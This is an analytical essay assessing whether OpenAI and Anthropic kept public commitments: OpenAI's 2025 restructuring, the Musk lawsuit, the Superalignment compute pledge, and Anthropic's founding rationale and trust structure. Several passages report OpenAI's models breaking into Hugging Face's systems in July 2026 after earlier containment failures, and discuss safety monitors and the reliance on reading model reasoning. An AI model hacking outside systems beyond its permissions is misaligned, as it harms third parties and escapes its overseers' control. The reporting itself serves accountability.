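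OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is headquartered, to accept the plan. After almost a year of talks, they agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions, and OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. By late 2026, the Foundation's share had fallen to about 22.5% and Microsoft's to 23.3%.

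The OpenAI Foundation lost less control than its stake suggests, provided its own directors are willing to use the control it kept. Ebrahim concluded that the nonprofit had given up nearly three-quarters of its control, but votes for OpenAI's directors are not proportional to shares. The Foundation owns a special class of stock that gives it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explains that other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. These shareholders held 74% of the shares at closing, so they would have needed about nine-tenths of their own votes to remove a director.

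That proviso matters because the Foundation and the company have nearly the same board. At closing, Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation's board overruled the company's board to protect the mission, most of its directors would be overruling a board they also sit on.

The attorneys general insisted on stronger terms for safety and security. When deciding such matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The mission does not have to come first on other matters where it may conflict with profit, such as lobbying.

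The nonprofit gave up its special right to govern AGI as well as the profits above the caps. Trading those profits for a 26% stake leaves it with more money if OpenAI is a large but ordinary success, and less if OpenAI succeeds on the scale the caps were written for. In the example of the single investor, the stake would bring the nonprofit $13 billion out of $50 billion, compared with nothing under the cap. Out of $500 billion, it would bring $130 billion, compared with $400 billion under the cap.

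A warrant, a right to receive more shares later, makes up some of the difference. It pays out if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares it covers is not public. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution when its committee reviews a model. OpenAI says the payout depends on the price at the end of the 15 years, so it rewards long-term growth more than speed. But it still gives the body that can halt a release a large financial reason not to.

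The attorneys general also made the company adopt the Charter, including the promise to stop and assist, as the principles it uses to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". It may be weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI did not write the Charter into the company's certificate of incorporation, which would have made the promise legally binding. In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named a newer set of five principles as the guide to its work, though the Charter was still on its website.

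Taylor (2025), who chaired both boards, argued for the new structure in *Built to benefit everyone*. He stressed that the nonprofit remained in control and now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation has been slow to spend those resources, though by the end of 2025 it had owned its shares for only two months. Its shares and rights to shares were then worth about $167 billion, and it had given out about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It has since planned to spend at least $1 billion within a year.

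### Musk v. Altman

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves unjustly, and that Microsoft had helped them. In a charitable trust, the recipient must use the donated money only for a stated public purpose. Musk wanted the for-profit structure undone, Altman removed from the board, and a sum paid to charity. Goldman (2026) put that sum at $150 billion in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*.

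The case therefore depended on what the founders had promised one another. Musk told the jury that it was "very simple" and that "it's not OK to steal a charity". Brockman testified that his own stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a lab free from financial obligations. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit for ever, that Musk had known this, and that he had donated without conditions.

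Musk's own conduct also helped OpenAI's case. Before he left in 2018, he had proposed taking control of OpenAI, either through a majority stake in a for-profit arm or by folding it into Tesla. Altman testified that these attempts had worried him because the founders "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Musk's proposals make it hard to believe that he considered the nonprofit form essential. But they don't show that OpenAI was free to abandon it, since a charity owes its duties to the public rather than to any one donor.

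On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, so they presumably thought he knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong by 2021. OpenAI had announced its for-profit arm in 2019. The jury's role was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury ruled on whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the mission.

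Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He has a point about the merits, but he is unlikely to get them heard. When he learned of the alleged wrong is a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's answer to such questions. Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

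The attorneys general would not have faced Musk's difficulties, because enforcing a charity's purpose is their job. California's attorney general declined to join his suit in April 2025, and six months later both offices accepted conditions instead of suing. As a result, no court has decided whether OpenAI's founders broke their word, and it is possible that no court ever will.

### Did the mission need the money?

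Twelve former employees filed a brief in the case in April 2025, arguing that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then moved to Anthropic, a direct competitor, declared that the Charter had been a smokescreen that attracted idealistic recruits and did nothing to restrain the company. Markov was well placed to know what OpenAI told its recruits and whether they believed it, but less so to know whether its leaders had been insincere when they wrote the Charter. The Charter's mention of substantial resources suggests that they were fairly open about needing money.

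OpenAI's lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026). Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, more than a thousand times what Musk had donated. This supports their argument, because no charity could have raised that much from gifts, and the Charter committed OpenAI to staying at the forefront of AI.

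But OpenAI's need for capital doesn't justify every term it accepted. Microsoft invested over $13 billion while the caps were in place and the nonprofit had full control. Ebrahim points to the insurer Health Net, which gave a charitable foundation 80% of its equity when it stopped being a nonprofit in 1992. OpenAI probably couldn't have matched that figure because, unlike Health Net, it was trying to outspend Google. But it might have kept a cap, or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, if it had accepted less money or raised it more slowly. The Charter required OpenAI to stay at the cutting edge, not to reach AGI first, though it is hard to say how much less OpenAI could have raised and still met that requirement.

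### How the nonprofit has used its powers

Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 is the best evidence so far that the Safety and Security Committee affects OpenAI's releases. He said the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more data had delayed others "many other times", and that nobody had pushed back. He didn't name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee prevented something dangerous or only asked for a little more testing.

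In September Not For Private Gain reviewed OpenAI's 20 main commitments to the attorneys general. It found OpenAI compliant on five, including the committee's power to halt releases, and presumed compliance on another eight because there was no public sign of a breach. It judged OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" on three commitments, which were to put only the mission first on safety issues, to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. It rated the protection of teenagers as partial and the status of the board committees as uncertain, and left two commitments open because their deadlines had not passed. Campaigners wrote the assessment, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could, and the eight presumptions reflect how little the public can check. They marked OpenAI compliant on the Charter, for instance, because the document was still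 online.

Staffing may be the most serious of these problems. The committee consists of part-time directors, and there was no public evidence that anyone at the Foundation worked full-time on overseeing the company. It is unclear whether the committee knew about earlier containment failures before OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Taylor, the Foundation's chair, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research. He answered that the public benefit corporation "does AI research and ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was right that the Foundation isn't a laboratory, but he didn't mention that the attorneys general had also made it the company's safety overseer.

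On 9 September OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as the second director to sit only on the Foundation's board. The appointment met a commitment about six weeks before the deadline and gave Kolter an ally with relevant expertise. In October *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, pointed out that nine of the 11 Foundation directors still sat on both boards. It also listed directors' and executives' outside interests. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all hold shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring.

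### Verdicts

- Research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (2015): broken. By late 2024 OpenAI had accepted money that would become debt unless it restructured, which is a financial constraint on any reading. It deleted the phrase only afterwards.
- Remaining a nonprofit (2015): too vague to judge. The founders announced a nonprofit without saying for how long, and the court did not decide whether they had promised Musk anything more in private. The nonprofit still exists and still appoints the company's directors.
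- AGI that benefits all of humanity (2018): too vague to judge.
- Stopping to assist a safer project that is close to AGI (2018): not yet tested, as far as anyone outside can tell. If OpenAI announces AGI with a safety-minded rival just behind it, critics will reasonably ask why it never considered the clause.
- Minimising conflicts of interest (2018): too vague to judge, because OpenAI set no limit on outside holdings. Altman's stakes would fail most limits it might have set.
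- Capped profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit (2019): rewritten before it was tested. OpenAI removed the caps while it was still losing money.
- AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern: rewritten before it was tested. OpenAI dropped this in October 2025, about a year before Altman expected to have a system he would call AGI.
- A safety committee able to hold back models (2025): kept, on Kolter's sworn evidence. Nobody has yet seen the committee block a release that OpenAI badly wanted.

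## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power to superintelligence safety

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would put 20% of the computing power it had secured so far towards making superintelligence safe. Unlike most of the company's promises about its mission, this one had an amount and a deadline. Ten months later, OpenAI closed the team that led the work.

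### The announcement and the plan

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". This forecast explains their hurry, though it is almost impossible to disprove because they wrote only that these things "could" happen.

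Their goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, or by July 2027. They called the goal incredibly ambitious and warned that they might not succeed. In a footnote, they added that solving the problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community, with evidence and arguments, that they had solved it. They committed to the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

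One of the main alignment methods at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give more of the kinds of answers people rate highly. It works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever expected it to fail for AI much smarter than its supervisors, so they planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI could then use vast amounts of compute to run this system and align stronger ones with it.

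Nobody should trust alignment research done by an AI that is not itself aligned. The team therefore planned to train the automated researcher using other AI systems to help people judge work that was too hard for them to judge alone. It would study how the model behaved on tasks that people couldn't supervise, and search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the model. It would also train some misaligned models on purpose to test whether its methods caught them. All of this involves training and running large models, so the team could do little of it without chips.

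### What 20% could mean

After the announcement, Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). The quote leaves out "secured to date", which makes a large difference once a fleet grows, as in the Larkfield example.

Suppose another lab has 100,000 chips in July 2023 and doubles that number every year, to 200,000, 400,000 and then 800,000. It would have 1.5 million chip-years of computing over the four years.

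| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety | Chip-years over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever the lab has each year | 20,000, rising to 160,000 | 300,000 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet, in every year | 20,000 | 80,000 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the July 2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5,000 | 20,000 | 1.3% |

OpenAI's wording rules out the first reading, though a casual reader would probably have assumed it. The other two fit the wording, but the pledge is four times as large under one as under the other. "Secured" is also ambiguous, because it might include chips OpenAI had ordered or contracted to rent but did not yet have.

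The team didn't know which reading applied. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The pledge could have meant 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn, who was writing for Fortune, that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said the team got a share of the company's ordinary quarterly compute budget, and that this share was never close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,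 was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker, for its 2026 investigation of Altman, that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute rather than the pledged fifth, according to the passages in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputed that but did not give a different percentage in those passages. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic.

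The same people may have spoken to both publications, so these two reports may not be independent. Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares. But Leike criticised OpenAI under his own name, writing in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He later told The New Yorker that the pledge had been "a pretty effective retention tool". Leike now works for a competitor, but OpenAI has not published how much computing power it actually provided, which would be an easy way to answer him.

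For the lab with the doubling fleet, 1% to 2% of the first year's total is 1,000 to 2,000 chips. Even the least generous reading that assumes a steady allocation requires 5,000. If the fleet had already doubled, the same percentages would give 2,000 to 4,000, which is also too few. Such a small start is compatible only with the reading that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year, and the team ended before then.

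### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left within hours of each other in mid-May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever had voted to fire Altman the previous November, said publicly that he regretted it, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said Sutskever had no part in directing the team from then on, contrary to reports that he was still leading it remotely. They also said he was the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Five of them thought the compute shortage got worse after the failed firing. Another said it had affected the team from the start, which makes it harder to explain as punishment for Sutskever's vote.

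OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. The team had published some research, including experiments in December 2023 in which a less capable model supervised a more capable one. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI's safety work had to keep pace with "the stakes of each new model". They described an approach based on rigorous testing, security and "harmony of safety and capabilities", with more emphasis on models under development than on theories about future ones. A reasonable argument for this is that researchers can run experiments on existing models. But OpenAI had set up Superalignment because it expected methods that worked on current models to fail on much smarter ones.

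Other safety researchers were leaving too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at OpenAI and only about 16 were left by August. He said the departures were not coordinated and described people "individually giving up." His count is one former employee's estimate, and it depends on whom he considered to be working on AGI safety.

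### Who took over the work

OpenAI did not create another team with both Superalignment's goal and a stated share of compute. Commentators often call two other groups its successors, but they had different jobs. One of them, AGI Readiness, studied how prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its senior adviser, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, writing that his research would be "more impactful externally", according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal website. Calcalist reported that OpenAI disbanded the team.

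Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, under Joshua Achiam. Its purpose was to promote OpenAI's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. "Alignment" here meant keeping the company to its mission, rather than keeping AI systems to human intentions as it had for Superalignment. In early 2026, OpenAI broke up the team and moved its seven employees elsewhere. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and left that summer.

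In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), it was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Two other senior safety and ethics staff, Sandhini Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, also left that summer. *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation.

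The next dispute was over Preparedness, the team that assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*) and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it now called head of safety. The two accounts largely agree about who does what but differ over whether several specialists with a common manager are still a team.

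By late 2026, Glaese and Jain held the most senior safety jobs, and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, was setting out the long-term plan for alignment. None of them has publicly taken responsibility for the 2023 pledge.

### Whether OpenAI cut the work or spread it out

OpenAI's best defence is that closing a team is different from stopping its work. Leike and Sutskever wrote in 2023 that they expected "many teams to contribute", and they pledged the compute to the problem rather than to their own group. There are also good reasons not to separate alignment from other research. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki argued that progress on alignment had mostly come with general progress in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback was a safety method that also made chatbots useful. Researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after building models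 that reasoned in writing.

OpenAI has also shown it will give up some speed for safety. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It also reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had moved staff to security, safety and alignment. A small separate team could not have taken these steps on its own authority.

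But they are mostly safeguards for models that OpenAI had already built or was about to train. In 2023 OpenAI had described Superalignment's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT, so counting that existing work towards the 20% would contradict the announcement. The distinction is less clear than it was, because models that can hack other companies unaided are closer to what Superalignment was worried about. But detecting misbehaving agents is still a different task from learning how to build agents that don't misbehave.

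OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This figure is unrelated to the pledge. Inference means running a model rather than training it. If a lab monitored inference that took up a tenth of its compute, monitoring at that rate would add only 2% of its total. The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that OpenAI did not state what share of its total compute it monitors.

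An OpenAI representative undermined the defence when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or something close to it). According to Tech Brew, the representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing". The reply suggests that no recognisable group was responsible for this work. It is weak evidence that nobody was doing it, since the representative may not have known the term, and Pachocki published a long essay on the subject five months later.

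To show whether it kept the pledge, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute it had secured by 5 July 2023 and how much it has used each quarter since then on aligning systems more capable than people. The second figure would have to exclude product safety and routine monitoring, and specify the type of chip, because newer chips do more computation per hour. The number of researchers working on the problem each year would show whether staff had moved or the effort had shrunk. Outsiders can't work out these figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described even its estimates of the labs' total compute as tentative.

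OpenAI probably has most of the records. It has tracked the number of experiments per researcher since January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). In November 2026 it began letting four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It could ask one of them to check its compute accounts too.

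The figures might even favour OpenAI. The pledge was for a fixed amount, so it gets easier to meet as the fleet grows. In the fourth year alone, the lab with the doubling fleet could meet the more generous fixed reading (80,000 chip-years) with a tenth of its chips, and the stricter one (20,000) with a fortieth.

### The four-year goal

OpenAI still has the same basic plan. In September 2026 Pachocki listed building an automated AI researcher and "iterating with it on the alignment problem" as part of the company's first priority. By OpenAI's measurements, that researcher could not yet work alone. A person had to step in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents successfully completed in four to eight hours, and researchers seldom handed over high-level planning. OpenAI expected the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the main bottleneck.

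Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that OpenAI was gradually losing the ability to rely on reading its models' reasoning, its main way of checking whether alignment had worked. He thought a satisfactory theory of how models generalise was unlikely to come soon without help from more powerful AI. He also wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

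Under the 2023 footnote, OpenAI has to convince the field that it has solved the problem. Ten months before the July 2027 deadline, its own chief scientist was still not convinced. AI research is moving fast enough that this could change by then. The original plan relied on such acceleration, since most of the progress was to come after OpenAI had built the automated researcher.

### Verdicts

- 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 (2023): broken. The team apparently got less than even the least generous steady reading required, and OpenAI closed it 38 months before the four years were up. On the most lenient reading OpenAI could still spend the compute through other teams by July 2027, but it has given no sign that it is trying to, and Murati reportedly called the commitment unrealistic while the team still existed.
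- Solving the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years (2023): not yet tested, because the deadline is in July 2027. OpenAI looks likely to miss it. That would be a failed ambition rather than a broken promise, since Leike and Sutskever said from the start that they might not succeed, though they had also expected to have the compute.

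## Anthropic's founding argument that a safety-minded lab should build frontier AI

Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic in 2021. They argued that people who feared powerful AI should build it themselves, both to study it and to influence how others built it. Jan Leike joined them in 2024 after giving up on OpenAI.

### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of research, and his group did much of the work to scale up its language models. Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Researchers at the time considered a few dozen chips large scale, and some of his colleagues wanted to grow the models more gradually. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. Since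 the founders were building OpenAI's large models themselves, they can hardly have left because it was building them too quickly.

Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left OpenAI over how it did things, not over the Microsoft deal or selling AI products as such. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when he could pursue his own with people he trusted. In Hao's more personal account, the Amodeis complained to colleagues that Altman was manipulative. The two accounts are compatible, because distrust of Altman could also be politely described as a difference in vision.

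How good the founding argument looks depends partly on which version is closer to the truth. A second lab with better leaders is a sensible remedy if the trouble with OpenAI was its leadership, but if the trouble was the speed of the race, a second lab probably makes it worse.

### The argument, premise by premise

Anthropic set out its case in the 2023 essay *Core views on AI safety*. The argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. Several of the founders had worked out these laws at OpenAI in 2019. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about tenfold a year, and training one still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so there was plenty of room to keep scaling. Anthropic concluded that most or all knowledge work might be automatable before long. It acknowledged that working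 on AI may have biased its view, but this forecast has held up well.

Even if AI would have kept advancing without Anthropic's founders, it might have advanced more slowly. Hao argues that before ChatGPT no other company or investor was willing to put comparable sums into scaling. If she is right, the founders' work at OpenAI helped start the race that they later gave as a reason for founding Anthropic. Her point is a stronger objection to that work than to the decision to found Anthropic. By 2021 GPT-3 was public and had already led DeepMind to move resources into language models, so progress might not have been much slower without Anthropic.

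Anthropic has since described its position as "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier. A commenter on the forum Hacker News, kouteiheika, quoted the passage and criticised it on other grounds, objecting to Anthropic's military work and warning that the rich and powerful would monopolise the technology. The founding argument does not really answer this warning, because a lab can be very careful with its models and still concentrate power.

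The next premise is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic expected that the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety techniques, such as Constitutional AI, also work only on large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written list of principles. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger will have to come from those models. These reasons support giving safety researchers access to frontier models, but researchers can have access without owning the lab. OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside the company in November 2026. In 2021, though, nobody could count on a rival's permission, and a lab can withdraw permission when the findings are embarrassing.

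In the essay, Anthropic acknowledges that it must try to avoid a situation where "safety-motivated research accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies", while not falling so far behind that its research stops being useful.

The last premise, which Amodei calls the "race to the top", is that a careful lab can change how its rivals behave. If the lab adopts a safety practice that customers and recruits like, other labs have to copy it or look reckless. Amodei told Fridman that it doesn't matter if Anthropic loses its advantage when others copy it, since the point is to get every lab to adopt the practice.

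In *Anthropic*, his published notes on the essay, Andy Matuschak found it "awfully unpersuasive" on this point. He objected that it never discusses the incentives of the founders, funders and employees, who would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, or explains why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic later tried to address these incentives through its corporate structure.

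The argument also includes a condition for abandoning it. In what the essay calls a pessimistic scenario, where nobody can make very advanced AI safe, Anthropic's job would be to prove this and "sound the alarm". Anthropic said it would act as though that scenario might be real until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary, but it didn't specify what evidence would be sufficient. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would have no way to control the technology. That isn't enough under the essay's rule, which requires evidence against the pessimistic scenario.

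### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Anthropic never published a promise not to be the first to release a more capable model, though many early supporters thought it had made one. In the 2023 essay, it wrote that it generally did not publish its research on making models more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also wrote that it would be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities, but it could do both and still sell the best model on the market.

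The stronger promise comes from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed it had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier, and said so in a post that is no longer online. The writer Gwern Branwen then described a long talk with Amodei in late October 2022, from which he had understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for its safety research but give the public only "second-best models", waiting for someone else to release a better one before catching up. Nishad Singh, a former executive of FTX, which was also an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression.

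These memories agree on what Anthropic would release, though they differ on what it would build. Several employees later told a LessWrong writer that the release policy was "never an explicit commitment", though it might have been the company's de facto priority for a while. Amodei very likely did describe such a policy, since more than one person remembers hearing it, but it is much less clear whether he promised to keep it. Investors can easily mistake a description of current strategy for a pledge, and a founder raising money has little reason to correct them.

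At first, Anthropic behaved as Branwen remembered. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research rather than releasing it. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic wrote that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed by then.

The policy, if there was one, ended in March 2024, when Anthropic announced Claude 3 Opus as better than its rivals on most common benchmarks, a year after OpenAI released GPT-4. Anthropic did not say that its approach to releases had changed. In November 2026, the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of the best public models from OpenAI and Google.

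Anthropic still shows some of its old caution. It at first withheld its Mythos model from wide release and used it with partners to find and close security holes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. But it did so because Mythos was good at hacking, not to avoid provoking its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's October 2026 filing for a share listing to mean that its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its competitors if that fails. It is hard to see how a company with that plan could still want to avoid speeding up AI progress.

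The best defence of releasing Claude 3 is that everyone was racing after ChatGPT, so holding the model back would have lost Anthropic money and influence without slowing anyone down. That may well be right, but the same reasoning would excuse dropping almost any restraint that competitors don't share. Supporters who gave money or years of work because of the restraint would have wanted to know in 2022 that it depended on what competitors did.

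### Which practices rivals copied

Safety frameworks are the best evidence for the race to the top. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a promise to pause that the company later dropped. OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, though no law required either of them to.

However, governments were pushing in the same direction. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, Britain asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle more capable models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to write frameworks, and the European Union and California have since made some of this compulsory. The idea also wasn't Anthropic's alone, since METR had helped develop it. At most, the dates show that Anthropic went first and gave governments a working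 example to point to. That is still a contribution, because officials find it easier to demand something a company already does.

Practices that no government asked for are a better test of Anthropic's influence on other labs. In May 2023 Anthropic published the "constitution" it used to train Claude, and a year later OpenAI published its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic, although users were also demanding to know why ChatGPT refused things. Amodei's favourite example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, had previously led that work at OpenAI, so Anthropic can take credit for spreading it but not for starting it.

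Labs can also copy each other's weaker practices. When Altman explained in May 2025 why OpenAI wanted to become a public benefit corporation, he pointed out that Anthropic and xAI already had that structure. Anthropic had chosen it to give its mission more weight than an ordinary company would. OpenAI used the precedent to move away from profit caps and a nonprofit's right to govern AGI.

Anthropic's record on regulation is similarly mixed. In 2024 it asked California's legislators to weaken SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, by removing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Critics saw this as a safety lab lobbying against safety law. After the bill's sponsor made changes, Anthropic said the benefits probably outweighed the costs but did not endorse it, and the governor vetoed the bill. A year later Anthropic endorsed a narrower bill, SB 53, which became law,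 as its defenders can fairly point out. Nobody knows whether a bolder position in 2024 would have saved the stronger bill.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors of such companies have wide latitude, so who chooses them matters a great deal.

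Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust for that purpose in 2023. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust, explains that it is a "purpose trust", which trustees manage to achieve a purpose rather than to enrich beneficiaries. It has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. They hold special Class T stock that at first let them elect one of five directors and would let them elect three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. They also get advance notice of some major decisions.

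Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* called the Trust an experiment and explained that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. Some provision like this is reasonable, because it would be reckless to run an experiment with no way to fix mistakes. But AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, and so hadn't shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The override would hardly matter if the threshold were 95%, but at 60% a few large investors might be able to use it.

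A paper that Fortune (2026) described in June judged Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's but warned about the investors' "kill switch". The Trust's great advantage is that its trustees are different people from the company's directors, whereas nearly the same group sits on both of OpenAI's boards.

The Trust was slow to use the power it did have. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops (2026) counted seven board seats in early October. The Trust controlled four, but one had been empty since its appointee Jay Kreps resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, has the deciding vote in a tie, so for at least five months the shareholders' directors could win any vote that split along those lines, even though the Trust controlled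 a majority of the seats. loops also noted that an unpublished voting agreement might restrict whom the Trust can appoint.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 under a new structure that almost completely protects the founders' control from public investors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust still elects a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy Class A shares, which split the other 49.9%.

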